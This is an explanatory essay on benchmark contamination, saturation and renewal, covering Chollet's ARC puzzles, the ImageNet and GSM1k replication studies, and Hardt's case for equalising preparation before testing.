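# Should AI benchmarks be continually replaced with new problems?

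## What it means to engineer a system for a benchmark, and why new problems are proposed

A benchmark is a fixed procedure for comparing AI systems. Usually, every system answers the same set of problems and gets a score, such as 72%, based on checking its answers against known ones. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) credited benchmarks with much of the field's progress because they are reproducible, the same for everyone and cheap to run many times.

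The fixed problems are also the weak point. A developer who knows them can prepare a system for them, and some of that work will raise the score without making the system better at anything else. Such work is developer-specific engineering. Chollet, then a researcher at Google, pointed to Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, where winning models are often so specialised that nobody can use them on the real version of the problem. (The general observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it goes by the name of Goodhart's law.)

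One remedy for scores inflated by preparation is renewal, which means replacing some or all of the problems with new ones. But benchmarks also become less useful because systems improve. A benchmark is saturated when the top systems score too close together for it to distinguish them. This often happens near the maximum score, around the noise ceiling, above which differences in score reflect faulty problems or grading. If preparation did not inflate those scores, the top systems will score just as close together on new problems of the same difficulty.

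A score alone does not show which of these has happened. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) opens with two students who both get 92% in an exam. Their marks would be the same even if one of them had practised on the same questions. With an AI system, the examiner also cannot inspect what the system saw in training.

### Who gets to see the problems

The obvious defence is to keep the problems secret, which benchmark makers do to varying degrees. Anyone can read the problems in a public set, while those in a private set are hidden from developers. A semi-private set is a compromise, which testers show only to models they reach through an outside interface. It exists because commercial models usually run on their owners' servers, so testers have to send the questions to those servers.

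In the ARC puzzles, the solver infers a rule from a few examples drawn on small coloured grids. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) lists 400 public training puzzles, 400 public evaluation puzzles, 100 semi-private puzzles and 100 private ones. It describes only the private puzzles as free of leakage, and qualifies this with "theoretically". The competition's organisers reported record scores only on the private puzzles.

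To keep a set of problems fully private, the testers have to run each developer's program themselves, because a developer's own machine could keep a copy of the problems. *Continual-ARC* (2026) describes this arrangement as one in which "the code comes to the tasks." It works for researchers willing to submit their code, but not for a company that sells access to a model and won't hand over the model itself.

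### Contamination and overfitting

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's problems or answers in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, because developers train language models on huge quantities of web text and public benchmarks are on the web. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), researchers trained dozens of small language models on text into which they had deliberately mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test questions from MATH, a widely used mathematics benchmark. Scores rose with the number of copies, most sharply at around 100, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies. The models had at most 344 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so the figure of 100 copies probably does not carry over to large commercial models, though the direction of the effect is more likely to.

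Exact copies of test questions are the most obvious case of leakage. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) also counts training examples that reword a test question and examples that merely come from the same distribution, as when someone splits a benchmark at random and trains on half of it.

Overfitting is a wider notion that covers preparation by hand as well as by training data, and its kinds differ in how far the benefit of the preparation reaches. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the ARC benchmarks, distinguishes two kinds. Task-specific overfitting helps only on the particular problems the developer has seen. The foundation showed how far this can go with a harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can use during a test. Its harness scores 100% on every one of the foundation's public test games by replaying recorded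 human moves, which are useless on any other game.

Domain-specific overfitting is preparation for a whole type of test, for instance by training on many artificial lookalikes, and it still works when the problems are replaced. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares a model that has seen three school mathematics questions of a certain style with one that has seen 10,000. The first may still need some reasoning to answer the next question, while the second can rely on "muscle memory", even if no copy of that question was in its training data. Keeping the test set private doesn't prevent this, because the developer never needed to see it. *Benchmark Contamination* makes the general point that withholding the test questions prevents only one way of inflating a score.

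Training a system on 10,000 questions is fine if the buyer wants a machine that does school mathematics. Chollet grants that performance on a task is the right measure when that task is the end goal. The problem arises when someone treats the score as evidence of a broader ability to reason.

### Generalization for whom?

Generalization is, loosely, the ability to handle situations that differ from those already encountered. Most of the argument for replacing benchmark problems with new ones depends on an ambiguity Chollet noticed in "already encountered".

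System-centric generalization is a system's ability to handle situations it has not met before. This is the usual sense of generalization in machine learning. For example, an engineer trains an image classifier on labelled pictures, then measures its errors on other pictures. This sense does not account for what the engineer knew and built in. Developer-aware generalization is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met before. The two notions are the same if one counts the developer as part of the system.

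Counting the developer matters because, as Chollet argues, developers can raise a program's skill by writing their own knowledge into it or by training it on more data. His example of the second method is a large lookup table that matches each new situation to the most similar stored one and returns the stored response. Given unlimited examples, such a table could play any video game well, but its ability to generalize would be as small as it was at the start.

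His example of the first currency is ANALOGY, a program that Thomas Evans wrote in the early 1960s to solve a standard kind of intelligence-test question: figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of these five? *A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric-Analogy Problems* (Evans, 1964) explains how it worked. Evans first described each drawing by hand as a list of points, lines and arcs. The program split each figure into objects, worked out relations among them such as INSIDE, ABOVE and LEFT, and checked which objects were rotated, rescaled or reflected versions of others. From this it built candidate rules for turning A into B. In one problem, the rule was to remove the dot and move the rectangle from inside the triangle to the left of it. The program then loosened each candidate rule just enough that it also turned C into exactly one of the answers, and chose the answer whose rule needed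 the least loosening.

Evans had not run ANALOGY on a complete test, but he estimated that it would solve between 15 and 20 of 30 questions. The median score for college-bound students on these tests rose from 17 in ninth grade to 20 in twelfth, so the estimate would place ANALOGY at a high school level if it were read as a student's score.

Chollet objects that the developer had access to the test questions and could work out the abstract form of the solution and write it as a program, so the developer was effectively solving the test. Evans's own account supports this objection better than Chollet's brief mention of that account does. The Educational Testing Service had given Evans a large stock of questions. When his first method of splitting figures into objects proved too weak, he wrote a stronger one. To handle a problem that matched a vertical change to a horizontal one, he added a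 step that swaps LEFT for ABOVE. He expected further changes, which he had already mostly worked out, to raise the program's score to perhaps 25 out of 30, and the credit for those extra five or so marks would seem to belong to him.

ANALOGY did not store answers. It could find the rule in a geometric analogy it had never processed, which is a narrow but real form of system-centric generalization. It is still a mistake to take its score to mean what a student's score means. Evans thought ANALOGY's chief value might be as a model for pattern recognition in later programs.

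### The big switch

A cruder way to do well on a benchmark is the "big switch", described by Hernández-Orallo (2016) in *AI Evaluation*. The program identifies which of the known problems it is facing and runs a hard-wired solution for that one. This works whenever the set of problems is small and public. Few developers go that far, but Hernández-Orallo thinks most systems embed what their makers learned from studying the problems, so that such benchmarks "actually evaluate the researchers, not their systems". Similarly, he thinks it was the team behind IBM's Deep Blue, with the help of a powerful computer, that beat Garry Kasparov at chess.

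A program of this kind can score much lower on new problems even when they are no harder. Suppose a benchmark has 20 types of problem, each worth 5% of the score. A developer studies them, writes hard-wired solutions for 18, and adds a switch that picks the right one for each problem. The program scores 90%. The benchmark's makers then write a second set of 20 types, no harder than the first, but only 2 of them are among the 18 the developer covered. The unchanged program solves only those 2 types and scores 10%.

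A second program, whose developers saw neither set, might solve half the problems in each. It would score below the first program on the old set, 50 percent to 90, but above it on the new set, 50 percent to 10. The second program also provides a check on whether the new set is harder. If its score had also fallen from 50 percent to 10, the new set would probably be harder, and the first program's drop would be weak evidence of preparation for the old set.

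How the new problems differ from the old ones also matters. If the makers had kept the 20 types and changed only the numbers in each problem, the switch would still have scored 90%. Similarly, *AGIBenchmark* (2026) treats a changed name or constant as a variation on a task, and uses "family" only for tasks that differ in content and in the structure of the solution. Chollet's criterion for games is that the simplest program that plays the old game perfectly should not play the new one perfectly.

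In *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems* (2017), Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues looked at about thirty programs that take intelligence tests, starting with ANALOGY. Very few attempted more than one kind of test, and many had parts or most of the solution built in. Among other things, they wanted a future benchmark to be "renewed", with new items generated or disclosed so that systems could not memorize them.

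### Why the supply has to be constant

Chollet's argument goes further than a call for one fresh set. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. A test of developer-aware generalization must consist of tasks unknown both to the system and to its developer.
2. Once testers have used a task, they can no longer count on its being unknown. Developers may have read it, or a model may have met it in training.
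3. So each further round of testing needs tasks that nobody has used.
4. Those tasks must differ in substance from the old ones, or knowledge of the old ones will carry over.

Hence the need, in his words, for "a constant supply of substantially new tasks".

Chollet leaves the second step unstated, and it is the step most open to question. It is clearly true for a public set but much weaker for a well-guarded private set, because the developer learns only a score. Chollet himself relied on a private set to keep ARC's competitions fair. A developer who can submit twenty versions and keep the best does learn something from the scores, but only slowly. The argument therefore supports replacing public problems often and hidden ones less often. Domain-specific overfitting becomes a problem at the fourth step, where keeping problems secret does not remove the need for novel ones.

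Chollet acknowledged that writing tasks by hand is laborious and does not scale easily, although crowdsourcing might help a little. It is also difficult to control how much generalization each handwritten task requires, and the tasks may be too similar. ARC had 1,000 tasks in 2019, and Chollet already suspected that many overlapped in concept.

### Moving the goalposts

A sceptic would say that if testers retire every test a machine passes, they will never have to admit that a machine has succeeded. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, described this pattern, now called the AI effect. Each time somebody got a computer to play good checkers or solve some simple informal problem, a chorus of critics replied, "that's not thinking".

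Chollet replies that the charge confuses the process of intelligence with its product. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, and we can safely infer the ability from the skill. A chess program may have acquired its skill differently. The researchers who designed it had the intelligence, and the program is a product of that intelligence. On this view, the critics were right not to say that such programs were thinking, and their only mistake was to assume beforehand that playing checkers well would prove that a program was.

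The reply is strong where developers did the work, as with the big switch. It is weaker for a system that learned for itself. Hernández-Orallo accepts that AI systems often solve tasks without intelligence, but still calls it unfair to deny that some of them, especially those that learn, behave intelligently to some degree. The invented example suggests how to tell the cases apart. If a system's score collapses on new problems that are no harder, the old score came largely from preparation, and replacing the test corrected a mistake. If the score holds, the system has passed, and anyone who then introduces a harder test has moved the goalposts. There can be good reasons to do this. The ARC Prize Foundation says openly that it wants to measure the remaining gap between AI and human ability, which it calls "definitionally a moving target". But the harder test then has a different purpose, and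 the system's earlier pass should still count.

Benchmark makers have found new problems in four ways. Some write them by hand, as Chollet did. Others use only questions that appeared after a model's training ended. A third way is to use opponents, either people trying to make the model fail or rival systems whose next move nobody can look up in advance. The fourth is to use a generator, a program that produces as many new problems with known answers as anyone wants, usually from a random seed. Chollet distrusted generators because a developer who works out the generating program has solved everything it can produce.

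## How benchmark scores drift from ability: saturation counts and rebuilt tests

New problems cost money to write, and they only help if preparation has inflated the old scores. So it matters how much of a typical score is preparation. A crude model helps:

score = ability + preparation

Ability here means the points a system would earn if its developers had never prepared it for the benchmark, and preparation means the points that such work adds. Suppose system A has ability 60 and preparation 2, while system B has ability 55 and preparation 12. B leads by 67 to 62, even though A has more ability. If both had 12 points of preparation, A would lead by 72 to 67, the same five-point gap as in ability. Both scores would overstate ability, but anyone choosing between the two systems would choose correctly.

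Goodhart's law applies to benchmarks because developers choose how to raise their scores. A developer who needs five more points will get them in the easiest way, and the score will be the same whether they come from greater ability or from preparation for the test. If preparation is easier, developers will do more of it once the score starts to matter, and it will probably grow fastest among those who care most about their place in the table. Scores become more misleading as developers prepare more, while the ranking is distorted to the extent that some prepare more than others.

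Comparing scores on an old test and a new one requires accounting for any difference in difficulty. If a single system scores lower on the new test, we cannot tell how much of the drop comes from harder problems and how much from losing the benefit of preparation for the old test. We can sometimes tell by comparing the drops across many systems.

### How many benchmarks are saturated

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) counted how many language-model benchmarks are saturated. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score achievable in practice. When the top models have similarly low scores, they call this stagnation, because a better kind of model may still score higher.

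To measure this, they divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the gap's standard error, which is roughly the difference chance alone would produce on a test of that length. If the result is R, the saturation index is exp(−R²). The index equals 1 when the five models have the same score and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out.

On a benchmark with 10,000 questions, the best model might score 90% and the fifth 88%. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions, here 100, in the error formula so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate the results. That gives a standard error of about 4.4 points, an R of 0.45 and an index of 0.82, which they class as high saturation. With all 10,000 questions in the formula, the standard error would be about 0.44 points and the index practically zero, so the two-point gap would count as a clear difference.

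The headline count therefore depends on a convention. When the team switched to the full number of questions, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band (out of five), although their ranking by saturation hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92). The index also uses the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so it does not measure whether scores are near the actual ceiling. Five models stuck at 40% can produce a high value, so the count does not separate saturated benchmarks from those where scores have stalled below the ceiling.

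Subject to those cautions, 29 of 60 benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those were at 0.9 or above. The team drew many of its candidate benchmarks from 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, kept only text benchmarks with usable leaderboards, and analysed 14 properties that might be related to saturation.

Many benchmarks seem to saturate early. Among those under two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age and test size had the most consistent effects when the team analyzed the benchmarks' properties together.

 

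Larger tests were less saturated, but this is partly built into the index, because more questions shrink the standard error. Benchmarks that experts compiled were less saturated than others of similar age. Experts may write questions that are harder to prepare for, or the questions may simply be more difficult, so that models had to improve more to saturate them.

Hiding the test data made no meaningful difference to saturation, and Akhtar and colleagues conclude that secrecy alone does not protect a benchmark. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. If secrecy cut the saturation rate from 50% to 25%, we would expect one saturated private benchmark instead of two, and no statistical test could detect that difference. A system that has become more able will also do better on hidden questions. The finding is therefore weak evidence about saturation, and almost no evidence about whether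 secrecy prevents preparation for the test.

The whole study has the same difficulty because it is correlational. As a benchmark ages, developers get more chances to prepare for it and models also become more able. Both raise scores, and a benchmark's age does not show how much each contributed. Akhtar and colleagues favour repeated optimisation against a fixed target as the explanation, but acknowledge that their analysis does not identify the cause. Similarly, the 40 benchmarks with documented faults were more saturated than the rest, but they were also about 20 months older, so critics had more time to find the faults. The team recommends refreshing benchmarks periodically, though none of the six hypotheses it tested was about whether refreshing works.

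Akhtar and colleagues also distinguish two reasons why top models may have similar scores. The models may have mastered the task, which is progress, or the test may be too short, noisy or narrow to detect real differences between them. A benchmark that models have mastered has served its purpose, while one that can't detect their differences needs more questions, harder questions or finer scoring. Replacing the questions with new ones of the same kind and difficulty helps in neither case. However, writing such questions and running the same models on both sets is the direct way to find out whether preparation has inflated the scores.

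### A second ImageNet

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, was the main test of image recognition for most of the 2010s. Researchers tuned their systems against the same test images for years. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could.

They collected candidate pictures uploaded to Flickr, the photo site the original team had used, during a similar period. Paid online workers then looked at grids of 48 pictures and selected those that showed a named object. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who selected it became its selection frequency. The grids also contained original ImageNet pictures, so the team could estimate how often workers selected those and choose new pictures to match. The final set had ten pictures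 per class, 10,000 in all. The team did the same for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, with two graduate students in place of the original labellers.

Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and that of AlexNet, whose 2012 win set off the deep learning boom, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. It looks as though the models lost the gains that came from a decade of preparation for the original tests.

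However, the ranking hardly changed. The leading model fell to third and the fourth-place model rose to first, but both scored 72.2%, and AlexNet stayed in 64th place. Multiplying a model's old ImageNet score by 1.11 and subtracting 20.2 predicts its new score. A model with 60% on the old test would get 46.4% on the new one, a loss of 13.6 points, while a model with 80% would get 68.6%, a loss of 11.4. Later models came out of more rounds of tuning on the old test, so they should have lost the most if that preparation explained the drop, but they lost the least.

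Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. Chance could not explain the drop in scores, because it moves a score on 10,000 pictures by only about one point. To support their conclusion, they drew three test sets of correctly labelled pictures from the same pool. On the set matched to ImageNet, with an average selection frequency of 0.73, accuracy fell by 11.8 points on average. On a set with a frequency of 0.85 it fell by 3.2, and on the pictures that workers selected most often, with a frequency of 0.93, it rose by 2.1. Choosing different pictures therefore moved scores by about 14 points, as much as the range across nearly all the neural networks developed since AlexNet. The team could not rule out that some form of preparation had raised every model's score by the same amount, but that would not change the ranking.

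In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced much of the matched pictures' extra difficulty to noise in the matching, which they illustrate with coins. Suppose one pile of coins is rigged to always land heads and another is fair. If every coin is flipped ten times, any fair coins that happen to land heads each time will have the same record as the rigged ones, but they won't match them on the next ten flips. Flickr's raw pictures were on average less clear than ImageNet's, which an earlier team had already filtered. A Flickr picture with a high selection frequency from ten workers was therefore more likely to have got it by chance than an ImageNet picture with the same frequency.

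Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers rate each picture again. The original ImageNet pictures averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%. In the first study, the new ones had scored slightly higher. After correcting for the bias, they estimated that 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, give or take 1.5. Most of the drop came from the way the test was copied, and preparation may account for some of the remainder.

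### GSM1k

Language models gave more reason to suspect preparation, because their training data may contain the test problems. GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems released by OpenAI in 2021. A typical one asks how many pages James writes in a year if he writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned a similar set called GSM1k, which people wrote without help from language models.

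Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took a set number of steps to solve. Another person then solved it without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this check, and 1,375 of those passed a further audit. The team then cut the set to 1,205 so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K. In all, the team discarded more than four in ten problems, even though they required only arithmetic that children can do.

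Zhang and colleagues checked the difficulty more directly than the ImageNet team had. People who tried to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 new problems and 4.07 old ones, so the new set was perhaps slightly easier. Two language models trained only on data from before 2021, and therefore not on GSM8K, also did about equally well on both sets. A gap between a model's scores on the two sets would have pointed to a difference in difficulty, but one of the models, GPT-2, is so weak at such problems that its result is not very informative.

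The team tested models between April and July 2024, and newer models have long since overtaken all of them. The largest drops were about 8 points. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the copy, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no drop. Even the models whose scores dropped could do the mathematics. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model with over 25 times as many parameters.

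Drops this uneven are more likely to change a ranking than ImageNet's were. If one model leads another by five points on GSM8K but scores eight points lower on GSM1k, while the other model's score stays the same, the first model falls behind. The strongest models were fairly safe from this because their scores dropped least. The risk was greater for lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard that included GSM8K, many of which did substantially worse on GSM1k. Zhang and colleagues interpreted this as a case of Goodhart's law.

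Contamination explains part of the drop. If a model has memorised test questions, it should assign a high probability to their exact wording, and the models that did so tended to have larger drops. The rank correlation was only 0.36, though, and some models did not fit the pattern. The Llemma models' training data included a few GSM8K problems, yet their scores hardly dropped. A version of Mistral trained with step-by-step feedback on synthetic data had one of the largest drops, yet assigned the test questions a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have gathered training data that resembled the benchmark, or picked the version of a model that scored best on it.

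The leading models' developers may have filtered test questions out of the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough at arithmetic not to need to have seen the questions. The team leans towards the second explanation because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and it would be odd for the company to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

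A third possibility is domain-specific overfitting, which GSM1k could not rule out because its problems are deliberately of the same type as GSM8K's. *Soft contamination* treats near-duplicates of test questions in training data as a source of "shallow generalization", which extends to other questions of the same task that have no duplicates in that data. A small drop in score on a close copy of a benchmark is therefore good evidence only against memorised answers.

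### Hardt's case for rankings

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist featured in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians advised locking test sets away, but machine-learning researchers put them online and competed on them for years. That should have ruined the test sets, but the field still advanced. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt argues that accuracy figures do not carry over even between similar datasets, but that rankings do to a surprising degree. He regards rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks.

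The results on the second ImageNet support his view. He also notes that model rankings on CIFAR-10 largely agree with those on ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that is similar in size to ImageNet but otherwise as different as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

Under the score model, this may have worked because the competing systems were about equally prepared. ImageNet came with its own training set, so they had trained on much the same data, and in the ImageNot experiment the researchers made sure that they did. Hardt accepts that language models break this condition, because nobody outside the company knows what a model was trained on, and a worse model may have "crammed better for the test". He also says that including weak models in a ranking that combines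 many tasks can change the order at the top.

A correct ranking is also not enough for every use of a benchmark. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo compares a benchmark that ranks well to a compass, which is enough for a developer choosing between two designs. A regulator deciding whether a system is safe to release needs something closer to a certificate, because the best of several models may still be unfit for the purpose. Koyejo, who also worked on the 60-benchmark study, thinks the ranking itself can become wrong, because training aimed at a benchmark can distort it.

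### Giving every model the same preparation

Hardt's remedy is to equalise preparation for the test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) defines "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a test during training, such as adding practice questions in the same format. The paper does not treat this as cheating. It compares it to athletes training at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, after which the organisers let everyone do so.

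The researchers divided 56 base models, which had not yet had the later training that produces a chatbot, into those trained before and after November 2023. With the same amount of training compute, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K. They then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Afterwards the newer models led by half a point on each test, a difference that is not statistically significant.

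The extra training has to be sufficient as well as equal. If it added ten points to both systems in the opening example, A would reach 72 and B 77, so B would still wrongly lead. The method works only if preparation can add a limited number of points, such as 12, and B has already reached that limit while A has not. The results fit this explanation, because the older models gained far more from the extra training than the newer ones did. The researchers also tested it directly by training copies of the older models on the task, which gave the copies leads of 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K over the untouched originals. When they then trained both groups further on the same data, the leads shrank to 0.6 points.

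Another experiment showed that much of the newer models' lead on MMLU was skill at multiple choice. On ARC Challenge (school science questions, unrelated to Chollet's puzzles) and HellaSwag (a test of common sense), a model's answer is usually taken to be the option it finds the most probable continuation of the question. Scored this way, newer and older models did about equally well. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. Memorised MMLU answers could not have produced those leads on two other tests. Scoring MMLU by probable continuation removed nearly all of the newer models' lead there.

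Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They used Kendall's tau to measure how well each pair of benchmarks agreed on the order of the models. Without the extra training, tau averaged 0.52, meaning two benchmarks ordered about 76% of model pairs the same way. With the training, the average rose to 0.76, or about 88% of model pairs, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

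Agreement does not prove that the rankings are right, since the extra training might erase real differences and leave mainly the effect of a model's size. But one of the team's checks suggests that the training did not create the order by itself. They measured how well the base models, without the extra training, predicted text written in 2025, after every model in the study had been released. The resulting ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after the extra training, with an average tau of 0.78. For models that had already been through chatbot training, the average was only 0.51.

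### Can equal preparation replace new problems?

Equal training corrects for one kind of preparation, practice with the question format, better than new problems would. If someone had replaced all 14,042 of MMLU's questions with new multiple-choice questions, the newer models would probably have kept most of their lead, because they were better at the format. Equal training removed that lead without any new test questions.

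If model B has seen the test itself, training model A on similar questions will not give A the memorised answers, so B keeps its advantage. Fresh questions remove that advantage, as GSM1k did for some models. A tester worried about both memorisation and unequal practice on similar questions needs both remedies.

Equal preparation also doesn't suit Chollet's purpose of testing developer-aware generalization, because it begins by introducing every system to the task. It measures how good a model can become with training, which Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt call the model's potential. That is more useful to a company choosing a model to adapt than to someone who will use the model without further training. Equal preparation doesn't fix a saturated benchmark, because more training would push the top scores even closer to the ceiling.

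Hardt's group also has doubts about some forms of renewal. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the group has proved that progress can stall after a few rounds when people keep adding questions that defeat the current model. But equal preparation has practical limits too. The 2026 study required 1,464 separately trained models, and the team left out any model above 14 billion parameters to save computing. Many newer benchmarks come without training data, and some companies do not readily let outsiders train their models. The researchers blame the companies for this restriction, perhaps rightly. Even so, a tester who can only send questions to a commercial model cannot equalise its preparation but can still send it new questions.

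## ARC-AGI-1 and 2: hand-made puzzles that developers learned to mass-produce

Chollet tried from the start to make preparing for the test useless. ARC, later renamed ARC-AGI-1, came out in 2019 with puzzles that people wrote one at a time, each with its own rule.

A puzzle gives the solver a few pairs of grids, typically three. Each pair shows an input and the output that an unstated rule turns it into. The solver then gets a new input and has to produce the output. A grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and every cell holds one of ten values, which people see as colours and programs see as digits. In this invented example, 0 is the background, 3 is green and 6 is magenta:

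```
Example 1            Example 2            Test
3 3 0 0  ->  3 3     3 0 0 0  ->  6 6     0 6 6 6  ->  ?
3 0 0 6      3 0     0 0 6 6      6 6     0 0 6 0
0 0 0 6              0 0 6 6              3 0 0 0
```

The rules "cut out the green shape", "cut out the shape in the top left corner" and "cut out the larger shape" all fit the first example. Only the last also fits the second example, so the answer is a grid with two rows, 6 6 6 and 0 6 0. The solver gets two attempts, and an attempt with any wrong cell earns nothing.

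According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the puzzles were meant to be impossible to prepare for. Memorising a rule doesn't help if no other puzzle uses it, and three examples are too few for ordinary machine learning. The puzzles need no language or facts, only ideas that children typically have before they are four, such as objects, basic topology and small numbers.

The designers meant the 400 training puzzles, half of the 800 public ones, to show solvers every basic idea that the other puzzles would use. They relied on developers not knowing how the other puzzles would combine those ideas.

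### Hand-written operations and brute force

The first contest, on Kaggle in 2020, offered $20,000 in prizes and drew 913 teams. The winners solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a brute-force search over hand-written operations, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*.

Such a program starts with a library of small steps, such as "separate the shapes", "keep the largest" and "crop to what is left". Those three steps, in that order, would solve the puzzle above. The program tries chains of steps on the example inputs, keeps any chain that reproduces all the example outputs, and applies it to the test input.

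Searching these chains is difficult because their number grows exponentially with length. A library of 100 operations gives 10,000 chains of two steps and 100 million chains of four. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) describes the leading solvers of 2020 to 2022 as clever exhaustive searches that limited program length.

The developers supplied most of the intelligence here. They could study 800 public puzzles, work out what kinds of steps ARC rules involve, and write those steps down. If a hidden puzzle needed a step that nobody had thought of, the program's search couldn't find it. Still, the program did better than a big switch would have, because it found combinations of steps for puzzles the developers had never seen.

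Progress was slow, and the record had reached only 33% when the 2024 contest began (ARC Prize, 2024). Some researchers still build solvers by hand. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes one that uses no neural network and solves 13.33% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor, for a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle.

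### Training during the test

The 2024 contest offered over $1 million in prizes, and the foundation knew of at least seven well-funded startups that had shifted their priorities to ARC. A team called the ARChitects won with a score of 53.5% on the private puzzles. It used test-time training, in which a model keeps learning while it takes the test. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) outlines how the method worked.

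Before the contest run, the ARChitects trained a language model to write grids as text. During the run, they trained it again on each hidden puzzle's own examples. Three examples are very little to learn from, but developers can make more by altering them. A rule such as "cut out the larger shape" still holds when every grid is turned upside down or when green and magenta are swapped, so each altered copy is another valid example. The team used alterations chosen specifically for ARC.

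The program then used the retrained model to generate several answers, filling in possible grids cell by cell and dropping any partial answer to which the model gave too low a probability. To choose among the finished answers, it rotated or reflected the whole puzzle and had the model recalculate each answer's probability. Unlike a mistake, which may look probable in only one orientation, a correct answer should look probable in all of them.

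No developer had to write "keep the largest shape" into this system, so it relied less on its developers' knowledge of the puzzles than the 2020 programs did. But the developers knew that ARC rules usually still hold when a puzzle is rotated or recoloured, and they built that knowledge into both the training and the choice of answers.

They also had far more practice material than the 800 public puzzles. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes Michael Hodel's RE-ARC, which has a generator for each of the 400 training puzzles. Each generator can produce any number of new grids that follow its puzzle's rule. BARC used a language model to write generators for new rules, starting from a few seed programs. According to Nguyen and Trinh, the highest-scoring systems of 2024 and 2025 all trained on generated puzzles.

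### Reasoning models

Two weeks after announcing the 2024 winners, ARC Prize reported a "breakthrough high score" by OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. Reasoning models write out long workings before they answer, in which they can suggest a rule, try it on the examples and drop it if it fails.

The amount of reasoning varies enormously. Chollet and colleagues mention one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens (words or parts of words), while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000.

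The foundation sees reasoning models as a real advance in handling new problems. It notes that language models without this kind of reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. This is decent evidence against the simplest form of contamination, in which models memorize answers. Developers train both kinds of model on much the same web text, so memorized answers should have raised the plain models' scores too. It is weaker evidence against practice on grid puzzles, because the extra reasoning training that developers give reasoning models may have included many of them.

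By 2026, *PotARCin* (2026) could describe ARC-AGI-1 as nearly saturated.

### A harder set in the same format

The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It kept the grids and the two attempts but made the rules more complex. A solver might have to work through several steps, apply one rule after another, or treat a shape as a symbol for something else. People took about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve one from ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 puzzles in each of its public, semi-private and private evaluation sets.

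The foundation also checked more carefully that people could solve the new puzzles. For the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, it had relied on two people, who scored 97% and 98% and were probably unusually good. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a separate study in which 1,729 online workers averaged 76% on the public training puzzles and 64% on the public evaluation puzzles. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation recruited more than 400 people without special training and kept a puzzle only if at least two of them solved it within two attempts.

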